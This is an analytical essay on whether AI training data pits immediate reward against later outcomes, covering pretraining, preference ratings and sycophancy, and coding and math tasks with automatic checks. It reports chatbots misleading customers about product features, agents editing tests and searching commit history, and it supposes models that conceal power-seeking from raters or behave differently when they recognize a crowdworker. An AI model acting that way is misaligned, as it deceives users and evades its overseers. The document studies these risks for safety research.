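Pretraining text contains many examples of people weighing the present against the future, such as a memoirist describing a relapse into drinking, a personal finance columnist recommending paying off debt before taking a holiday, and an editorial writer arguing for a carbon tax. The training loss doesn't include these tradeoffs because it only measures how well the model predicts the text.

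In an invented story, a man who is saving for a house sees a motorcycle he wants. If the next words are "he bought it" and the model gave "bought" a probability of 0.6, its loss on that word is 0.51. The loss would be the same if he walked away instead and the model had given "walked" a probability of 0.6. Training corrects the model's expectations about what people do in stories, regardless of whether the purchase was wise. A model that cared a great deal about the distant future could still predict impatient characters perfectly well.

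Such passages could still influence what a model values when later training begins. A model trained on a lot of advice to save may tend to give that advice, and text about AI systems may affect a model's concept of itself. Pretraining could therefore give a model a concern for the long run without penalizing that concern. Any pressure against it would have to come from later stages.

### Are language models patient?

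If the text does leave a trace, it might show up in how models choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Researchers have borrowed this test from psychology, where a common model of human choice is:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay of D days, and a higher k means less patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) puts k at about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the language models tested. By these figures, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now to a typical person and at least $67 to a model.

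*Artificial Finance* (2025) likewise placed seven models toward the patient end of a comparison with 53 countries. Several models had results that make little economic sense, such as valuing a dollar later more than a dollar now. But *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found the reverse in GPT-3.5, which prioritized getting money sooner over getting more of it and appeared much less patient than people. All these models were trained on large amounts of human writing, so training on such writing doesn't by itself determine how patient a model appears.

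The 2023 study contains one hint that text matters. GPT's choices were somewhat more patient in languages that mark the future tense weakly than in those that mark it strongly. But the estimated annual discount rates were extreme in both groups, at roughly 1.7 to 1.9 for weak marking and 1.9 to 2.2 for strong marking, and languages differ in many ways besides grammar.

The answers can also be unstable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the first option could meet. A model with 4 billion parameters picked the option that missed the deadline about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. The strongest models, including several from the Claude family, were right at least 95 percent of the time. In *Temporal Preferences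 in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that prompts emphasizing the future led reasoning models to choose later rewards. If a model's choice changes with the prompt, it may reflect only the role the model has taken on.

*EconEvals* (2025) handles this better than most of the other studies because it reports both how patient a model is and how consistent it is. It asks a model to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and various larger sums later, and finds the annual interest rate that best fits the answers. A separate score measures how closely the choices follow a single rate, and another test gives the model a rate and checks whether it can apply it. At a delay of one year, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was both more patient and more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

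Even a consistent result wouldn't show that the patience came from pretraining. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models before and after their later training, using a large collection of psychology experiments that includes one on stress and delayed rewards. The versions with only pretraining predicted people's choices better, across three model families. The result covers many kinds of decision, not just patience, but it suggests that tests on finished chatbots are a poor way to learn what pretraining alone produces. Giving the same money questions to a model before and after its later training would be more informative.

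A larger gap separates these tests from beyond-episode goals. A model that recommends $120 next year over $100 today may just be giving sound financial advice. It receives neither sum and loses nothing by choosing. These tests don't measure whether it would give up its own reward in training for a later outcome, and a model could recommend that a user wait for a larger sum without having such a goal.

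### What a count of such passages would measure

Researchers have access to large collections of pretraining text such as the Pile and OpenWebText, so they could take a random sample of documents and count those in which a person chooses between an immediate reward and a later outcome. They would need to define such a choice carefully, because a search for words such as "tomorrow" and "will" would pick up weather forecasts and miss an account of a relapse written in the past tense.

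A good count could record which option people choose, how things turn out for them, and whether the author approves. These details probably matter more than the total. A thousand stories in which patient characters end up better off might affect a model differently from a thousand in which they die before enjoying the money.

Researchers could test how much the passages influence a model, which the count would not show, by training two small models and comparing their choices. One model would train on the original text, and the other on a copy with the passages replaced by other text of equal length. If the models' choices differed, that would be evidence that the conflicts described in the passages shape what a model starts out valuing.

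Counting the documents that describe choices between reward and later outcomes could not measure how often pretraining penalizes a concern for later outcomes. The loss would contain no real conflicts between the two whether 2 percent or 20 percent of documents described such choices.

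## Preference comparisons: ratings given now and outcomes seen later

After pretraining, developers commonly train a model on raters' choices between two replies to a prompt. A reader may act on a reply, unlike a pretraining guess about fixed text, and the reply that pleases them today may not serve them best next year.

### How a choice becomes a reward

Raters can't judge every reply a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to imitate their choices. It gives each reply a number, r. The widely used Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two of these numbers into the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

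P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If 70 percent of raters prefer A, the formula puts A's reward 0.85 above B's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model on these rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

Someone who asks whether to quit a job and compares two replies normally picks the more convincing one long before learning how quitting turned out. If the rater predicts well, the choice still favors the advice that works out better, so present reward doesn't conflict with later outcomes. Carlsmith's supervisors, who reward decisions they expect to raise profits, are an example. The two conflict when the rater would have picked the other reply had they known the outcome.

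Researchers could ask raters to choose between two replies, show them the outcome of each, and ask them to choose again. The share of comparisons in which the choice changes, called the label reversal rate, estimates how often reward in the data conflicts with the user's later welfare. Raters also change their minds for no reason, so the researchers would need a control group that chooses twice without learning anything new.

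The rate also counts narrow and lopsided preferences equally. If 55 percent of raters at first prefer the reply that turns out worse, a model gets 0.2 less reward for giving the better one, compared with 2.2 less if 90 percent do.

### Shopping advice with and without hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared immediate ratings with ratings given after the outcome. It simulated a marketplace, restaurant recommendations, and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops. A customer could choose one of three options or none. Every option had a price and eight features, some unspecified. The chatbot saw the full list, while the customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about the rest. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes wanted the lowest price.

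Two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as the chatbot. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and simulated what happened after the purchase. The customer talked to chatbots from two stores, made its decisions, and said which store's service it preferred. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the trained models on 1,200 other examples.

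For immediate feedback, the customer chose between the stores right after the conversations. For "partial hindsight", it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement. The researchers also scored each decision by its true utility:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying something that meets it scores the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid.

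A customer who needs 8K resolution and pays $1,860 when a $1,438 television also has it gets 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

These marketplace results are for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction scored from −1 to 1. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
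| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of decisions ended with a product that didn't meet the requirement. Most of these customers still gave the chatbot five out of five. The chatbot had learned to tell them that products had the features they wanted. In the restaurant and course settings, training Llama-3-8B on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility.

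The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot model itself to simulate them, PPO still produced a positive utility of 0.12. A false claim about a television's resolution can persuade the customer, but it doesn't change which television arrives in the simulation. The simulation helps the rater foresee outcomes without lengthening the episode.

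The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | True utility | Regret rate |
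|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received about equal immediate ratings, but once people knew the outcome, the one trained with hindsight was rated more than a point higher. Each person used only one chatbot, so the study doesn't give a label reversal rate, but it shows real people revising their judgments in the way the simulation assumed. In a separate check of the simulated customer, a majority of 30 people preferred the same store as Llama-3.1-70B in all ten scenarios, though ten is a small sample.

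Partial hindsight does not reveal the loss when a customer never learns of a better option. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one also qualified. The customer bought the $950 model and its racks were adjustable, so the outcome revealed no problem. A label reversal test would also miss this kind of loss unless raters learned what else had been available.

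We can't infer from this how common conflicts are in ordinary preference data, because Liang and colleagues designed the settings to contain them. The customers couldn't check any claims before buying. People who use chatbots for other things can often check what they get, for example by running the code or reading the cover letter before sending it.

### How much real use seeks advice

These conflicts should be most common where people ask for advice and live with the results later. Estimates of how much chatbot use fits that description range from about 6 to 29 percent, largely because researchers define advice differently.

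The low figure comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026. After filtering for unique users, about 639,000 remained, and in about 38,000 of them people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27 percent of these, careers 26 percent, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent. The definition of guidance excludes requests for objective information, which can also have delayed consequences, so a question about a drug's side effects might not count. OpenAI estimates that health care alone accounts for more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages, according to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026).

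The high figure is for what OpenAI calls practical guidance, which *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports as 28.8 percent of ChatGPT use worldwide. The category includes tutoring and brainstorming, which users may have little reason to regret. How-to advice alone makes up about 8.5 percent, according to *How2Everything* (2026).

Researchers outside the companies mostly work with public collections of conversations, which contain less advice. *How2Everything* found how-to requests in 5.5 percent of LMSYS-Chat and 3.4 percent of WildChat, two such collections. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated set of usage statistics, probably overstates the share of advice in all use because it excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex.

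A bigger problem is that what users ask for can differ from what is in the training data. Developers decide which prompts go to raters, and a company worried about bad relationship advice might include far more requests for it than its users make. Ratings can also conflict with later outcomes outside of advice, as when a user discovers months later that a spreadsheet formula was wrong.

### How often raters prefer agreement

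Flattery is the best-studied way for a reply to win a rating without helping the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it endorses what a user says although the user needs correction. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic. In that analysis, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

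But agreeing with a user who is right is no fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge both how valid each user's claim was and how far each reply endorsed it, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test examples, its verdict on whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched the human majority 92 percent of the time. They applied it to three datasets:

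| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement was harmless. On valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, meaning raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. With higher stakes, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

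Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to how each project collected its ratings. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public who compare answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF used paid crowdworkers, who chose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. If Bhattacharjee and colleagues are right, developers can change how many conflicts their data contains by changing who rates and what they ask raters to judge.

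These gaps are not conflict rates. A gap of 23 points could mean that the more agreeable reply won 23 percent of comparisons and tied the rest, or that it won 60 percent and lost 37 percent. The grader judged whether the user's claim was valid, not whether believing it harmed anyone.

Still, a modest lean in the ratings can have a large effect on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed how optimization magnifies such a lean. In a simple case of their model, every reply that endorses a user's false belief earns g more reward than every reply that corrects it. If the model endorsed the belief with probability p before training, the probability afterward is:

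p′ = p·e^(βg) / (p·e^(βg) + 1 − p)

β measures how hard training pushes toward high reward. Take some invented numbers. If 62 percent of raters prefer the endorsement, g is about 0.5. A model that endorsed the false belief 20 percent of the time would then do so 29 percent of the time at a β of 1, and 65 percent at a β of 4. But a model that started at 0.1 percent would stay below 1 percent even at the higher setting, since training has few endorsements to reinforce.

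Reward gaps in favor of agreement were common in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues. An average gap near zero, like Community Alignment's, is therefore little reassurance if flattery still reliably scores higher on a subset of prompts.

### Approval in conversations that may do harm

Evidence from deployed chatbots comes closer to later outcomes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

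The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might, for example, confirm a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate and severe cases together appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5 percent of those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of use. A preference dataset full of coding questions would probably contain few such cases, many fewer than one full of questions about partners and parents.

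To see whether users disapproved of conversations with disempowerment potential, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Approval was well below average, however, in conversations where there were signs that users had already acted against their values. In the December sample, some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, and some said, "It wasn't me." This roughly fits label reversal, in which people approve of the script when they get it and disapprove after they see its effects. In conversations where users had adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average, presumably because most of them never learned that it was false.

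This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers compared different conversations instead of asking the same person twice. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how users would have rated a more careful reply. The data also leave out users who regretted something but never came back to say so. In the December sample, about one in 5,600 conversations (0.018 percent) showed signs of regrettable action, which the researchers consider a likely lower bound.

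Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also only one part of training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best from groups of increasing size. Picking from larger groups did not much change the share of disempowering replies. The reward model favored such replies less than users' ratings did, but it didn't reliably penalize them.

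### When thumbs-up became part of the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update gave user approval more weight by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

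In a small trial before release, users seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". So within a single training run, one source of reward can penalize a reply that another favors, and whether the data contains a conflict depends on how the developers weight the sources. Using more live feedback would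 shift that balance further, as a later section discusses.

Using a classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 percent of personal guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. To create new training data, it generated artificial relationship questions, had Claude write two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against Anthropic's written principles for the model. On a test built from conversations where earlier models had flattered the user, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic notes that many other things changed between the two models, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement.

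A grader that applies written principles may be less swayed by flattery than a user, but both rate advice before anyone has followed it. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts how people acted afterward.

### An invented count

Suppose that 30 percent of the comparisons in a dataset concern advice, and that learning the outcome would reverse 10 percent of those. Both numbers are invented. The share of comparisons with a conflict is then:

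0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3 percent

In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, that makes 3,000 conflicts, assuming the other 70,000 comparisons contain none.

The first number is close to the broad estimate for practical guidance on ChatGPT. Using Anthropic's narrower 6 percent would lower the result to 0.6 percent. The second number, the reversal rate, is not based on any measurement. If hindsight reversed 1 percent of advice comparisons, the result would be between 0.06 and 0.3 percent, and if it reversed 30 percent, between 1.8 and 9 percent. Because the reversal rate is the more uncertain of the two numbers, measuring it in an experiment would narrow the range more than another survey of what people ask chatbots.

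In the same invented dataset, the advice the rater first chose also had the better outcome in 27,000 of the 30,000 advice comparisons. Preference training on these comparisons would usually reward a model for giving the advice with the better outcome, but would penalize it in the other 3,000. A capable model might learn to recognize cases like those 3,000 and give the advice the rater prefers only in those cases, even though its outcome is worse.

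### Which goals lose reward

These conflicts mainly discourage concern for the user's later welfare. A model with that concern would tell the customer that the cheap television lacks 8K resolution, or tell an angry user that their partner may see things differently, and would sometimes lose the comparison. A model that cared only about being honest, and not about what came of its reply, would give the same answer and lose the same reward. The update penalizes both models in the same way, so it partly discourages honesty rather than any goal that extends past the episode.

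In some of this data, a crowdworker plays a user who is thinking of quitting a job. The crowdworker has no such job, so by the formal definition there is no conflict between present reward and later welfare. A model that treats the request as real still loses reward for giving unwelcome advice. A model with enough situational awareness to recognize a crowdworker could flatter without hurting anyone and save its frank advice for real users.

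Preference comparisons select much less strongly against goals such as gaining influence because, as in the earlier bug-fixing task, a model that seeks influence usually does best by earning the reward. Sometimes the preferred reply may even add to its influence. In the data from Sharma and colleagues, users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they handed Claude decisions about their own lives. If a developer trained on those ratings, the model would learn to take over more of these decisions, whatever its motives.

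A model that openly asked for power would presumably get poor ratings, but one that understood its training would keep quiet about wanting it. Comparisons could penalize the quiet model only if it had to give up the rater's approval to gain influence, and questions about a rash or a résumé hardly ever present that choice.

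## Math and coding tasks with automatic checks: what the tasks allow

Developers like to train models on math and coding partly because a program can check the answers, so flattery doesn't raise the reward. In most of these tasks, nobody uses the answer afterward, so the model has few ways to affect anything later. Several developers have released their training tasks or described them in detail, so we can look in the tasks themselves for conflicts between reward and later outcomes.

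### How a math problem runs

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly released model and the 104,869 prompts that its developers used for reinforcement learning. Of these, 30,186 (29 percent) are math problems and 23,110 (22 percent) are requests for short programs. The rest test whether the model follows precise instructions or answers general questions well.

For each math problem, the model writes several attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens. A program puts the final answer into a standard form, compares it with a reference answer, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Such programs often find the answer by looking for a box the model puts around it, as Brown explains in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a talk on training agents. The check usually takes tens of milliseconds, according to *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large-scale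 training system.

The system checks short programs in a similar way, by running each one on a set of test cases. It bases the reward on how many the program passes, or on whether it passes them all. Some of the tests for Olmo 3 also fail programs that run too slowly, so the reward depends on speed as well as correctness, but not on how readable the code is.

A math answer has almost no way to affect later outcomes. The developers already have the reference answer, so the model's solution doesn't decide anything, and the next problem doesn't depend on it. The attempt does change the model through the training update, and a researcher might read it. For example, *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents that shows researchers the full record of every attempt.

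### What a letter costs

The remaining possibility is diverted effort. In Carlsmith's example, a model writes a letter instead of working on its math problem because it has calculated that the letter makes an eventual solution more likely. In doing so, it gives up whatever chance it had of earning the reward.

A model is least likely to solve the hardest problems, which are also where writing a letter would make the most sense. Writing a letter instead of solving the problem gives up an expected reward of 0.6 if the model has a 60 percent chance of solving it, but only 0.02 if the chance is 2 percent.

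The model might also both write the letter and solve the problem. Attempts in the Olmo 3 training averaged 14,628 tokens, less than half the limit, so a typical attempt had room for the same solution and a letter of several thousand tokens. The developers tried rewards for controlling length but didn't find them useful. Adding a letter to a typical attempt therefore probably didn't reduce the reward. But some attempts ran up to the limit, and in those a letter could crowd out the answer. For the smaller of their two models, the developers also removed problems that it already solved more than 62.5 percent of the time, so effort probably mattered more on the remaining problems.

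Training can even reinforce the letter, because the update makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including parts that didn't help. Failed attempts have the opposite effect. If letters don't affect success, the two effects should cancel out on average, so training should neither encourage nor discourage writing them.

Many developers do charge for length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simple rule in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct answer of L tokens earns:

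1 − γL

γ is a small number, so each extra token costs the same. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests a rule that compares each correct answer with other correct answers to the same problem:

1 − α · σ((L − m) / s)

Here m and s are the average and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, α sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the average length.

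Other rules let a response reach a certain length before reducing its reward. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a study of reasoning about video, uses a length reward that stays flat up to a target, so a model gains nothing by writing less than the target. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the penalty starts at 8,000 tokens and removes the whole reward by 16,000.

The next table shows how much reward a correct solution loses when a 2,000-token letter is added to it, for two invented problems. Here γ is 0.00001, α is 0.2, and the solution without the letter is assumed to be of average length for its problem, where solution lengths have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens.

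| Rule | Solution of 6,000 tokens | Solution of 12,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 32,000 tokens, no other charge | 0 | 0 |
| Free up to 8,000 tokens, no reward from 16,000 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fixed charge per token | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Charge relative to other correct answers | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Even the two rules that penalize every token do so only when the answer is correct, so a model that is going to fail anyway loses no reward for writing a longer response.

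Length penalties can leave a generous amount of reasoning unpenalized. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the model trained with a penalty had a median reasoning length of 4,012 tokens on a benchmark, about half its penalty-free allowance. Its accuracy was 20.9 percent, compared with 24.6 percent without the penalty, possibly because some tasks need long reasoning. Developers therefore have a reason to keep such penalties mild.

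Coding agents work over many turns, and *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) penalizes long turns separately. The length penalty reaches −0.5 for turns of more than 2,048 tokens, but the method caps the combined effect of this penalty and one for tool errors at 0.25 per turn. An agent could put its letter in the final turn, which is exempt from the length penalty.

Carlsmith sees wasted effort as a reason for optimism, because a model that works toward later outcomes will often score below the maximum even if nobody designs a test for it. Judging by the numbers above, this pressure against long-term goals is often weak. As in pretraining, it also discourages anything else that is useless for the task. A model can learn to stay within a budget without learning to care only about the near future. Carlsmith points out that a budget of tokens or keystrokes doesn't obviously translate into a limit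 in calendar time.

### How a repository repair runs

Developers also train coding agents on larger tasks, in which the agent repairs or extends an existing repository, meaning a software project's files and their history. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, released 32,079 such tasks from 3,617 repositories, each with a ready-made environment, and more than 120,000 others with installation instructions. Many tasks of this type start from a change that a programmer really made, and a typical one runs like this:

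1. The developers take the repository as it was before the change and pair it with a description of the problem. They keep the programmer's solution and a set of tests to themselves.
2. They run the tests with and without that solution. Some tests must fail without it and pass with it. Others must pass both times, so that they can catch a repair that breaks something else. The developers of the model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) validate their tasks this way and discard those that fail validation.
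3. The agent gets the description and its own copy of the repository in a container, which works like a small separate computer. There it reads files, edits code and runs commands.
4. When the agent stops, the system runs the hidden tests. The reward is 1 if the agent's version passes them all and 0 otherwise.
5. The next attempt starts in a new container with the original files.

Du and colleagues trained on 2,699 tasks with a setup like this, using groups of eight attempts. In one task, from the public project sepal_ui, the agent has one processor, 4 gigabytes of memory and 50 minutes. Throughout the run, agents could write up to 170,000 tokens per attempt, with no penalty for length. The system treats timeouts as noise and leaves them out of the update, so an agent that wasted all 50 minutes wouldn't necessarily be penalized.

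Much of the isolation is there to stop cheating. Before the team added its defenses, agents looked for the solution in the repository's history at rates of 4.6 to 20.5 percent and edited test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4 percent. The system now hides the history, restricts network access and withholds the tests until grading. Together with the fresh containers, these defenses also remove most of the ways an agent could affect later outcomes, because it can't leave a file for the next attempt or send one elsewhere.

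Training can use fewer resources without reopening those channels. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) gives each task an isolated workspace without using containers, and takes about 5 percent of the disk space that containers need.

### Passing tests and writing code that lasts

Repository tasks are the most likely to set present reward against later outcomes often, because software usually stays in use after the task is finished. Tests reward a repair that works now, but maintainers also need to understand the program and change it.

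Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, because they accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem, so some rejections mean that the tests missed a bug. The agents had one try and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

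A conflict exists only if writing better code lowers the chance of passing the tests. A rejected change doesn't establish this by itself, because cleaner code might have been just as likely to pass.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. It has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and at each stage the agent must extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files and later has to make it handle five more languages, which takes a lot of rewriting if the agent designed its original code only for Python.

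They tracked two signs of decay in the code, verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. To measure erosion, they weighted each function by the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length, then calculated the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 human-run repositories.

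The researchers also gave three models a prompt that listed bad coding habits to avoid:

| Model | Stages passed, plain prompt | Stages passed, quality prompt | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The code became much cleaner, and the share of stages that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. If the same happened in training with a reward for passing, cleaner code would lower the reward by about 0.02 per stage. But the drop was only 14 of 588 stages, and GPT 5.5 accounts for 11 of them. The plain-prompt figures also come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the difference. The cost per stage rose by about 12 percent on average with this prompt and another that asked for a plan first, so better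 code may also lose reward where developers penalize length.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used 1,377 benchmark tasks to test whether code that passes today's tests makes later work harder. They removed the contents of some functions, had an agent fill them in, and then gave an agent the same follow-up task on both this version and the human original. Both versions passed the same existing tests. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer follow-up tasks on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 points.

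Standard measures of the first version's complexity didn't predict which follow-up tasks would fail. Small changes in how the code checked its input or handled errors were better predictors. Among tasks where only one version led to success, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such changes.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They had agents make three successive changes to Python projects and ran each later task twice, once on top of the agent's own earlier changes and once on top of the human developers' changes. Across 1,996 pairs of runs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code, but in about two-thirds of the pairs that code was already failing tests from an earlier task. When the agent's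 code passed those tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code. They completed the new task without breaking earlier work 2.7 percentage points more often on their own code (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

This is evidence that current reward and later outcomes do not often conflict. If an agent harms later work mostly by failing today's tests, the action that earns the most reward now is also the best one for whoever works on the code next. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on maintaining code over time and likewise found that they had particular trouble with regressions, which are changes that break working code.

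The two studies may disagree because their tasks differed in size. Pan and colleagues used mostly small projects, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the developers' changes had a median of 17 lines, so a poor design was unlikely to cause much trouble. Patel and colleagues found their largest gap on a benchmark of longer changes across several files. Neither study compares the repair most likely to pass with the repair that is best for later work, so neither gives a conflict rate. Conflicts over maintainability probably exist, but they look modest and may be concentrated in larger tasks.

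### The missing maintainer

All of these benchmarks involve someone who has to work on the code later. In the training setups described above, nobody works on the code later, and the agent's repair never leaves the container. So there is no conflict under the formal definition, unlike in the earlier bug-fixing example, where the developers saved the code for a user.

A model can still lose reward by writing clean code, either from habit or because it believes somebody will use the code. Pretraining on human code could produce the habit without any goal behind it, in which case a penalty would weaken the habit rather than a concern for the future. A model that writes clean code because it expects somebody to use it could learn to save its careful work for real users, as could the model that recognizes a crowdworker.

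### One repair task, decision by decision

Suppose a company's program for importing sales records crashes when a record has no date, and the company wants to run the import tonight. The task description doesn't say what should happen to these records. The agent works in a container under rules like those of Du and colleagues, and it normally needs about 60,000 of its 170,000 tokens. The task and its numbers are invented.

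- **How many files to read before editing.** Reading a few more makes success more likely. Du and colleagues found that their agent went from about 3.5 files to 6.9 over training.
- **Whether to ask about the missing dates.** The company would want the agent to ask, because a wrong guess could spoil its accounts. In training nobody replies, and an agent that stops to ask scores 0. An agent that guesses passes 90 percent of the time.
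- **Whether to patch or rework.** A patch at the point of the crash passes 90 percent of the time. Reworking all the date-handling code would make it easier to maintain but passes 84 percent of the time, because more can go wrong.
- **Whether to add a test and documentation.** This takes 3,000 tokens, and the grader uses only its own tests.
- **Whether to leave notes for later copies.** This takes 2,000 tokens.

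In the table, "belief" marks a decision where a model gives up reward if it wrongly believes its work will survive the episode, and the number shows how much reward it gives up. "Length" means the same, except that the model gives up reward only if the budget is tight or the developers penalize token use.

| Decision | User's welfare | Lasting quality | Reward for other copies | Own future influence |
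|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read more files | None | None | None | None |
| Ask or guess | Belief, 0.90 | None | None | None |
| Patch or rework | None | Belief, 0.06 | Belief, 0.06 | None |
| Add a test and documentation | None | Length | Length | None |
| Leave notes | None | None | Length | Length |

Under the strict definition, every cell would be "none", because the agent's work affects nothing after the episode except through the update. For the entries on other copies, we assume that the model expects a later copy to inherit the repository.

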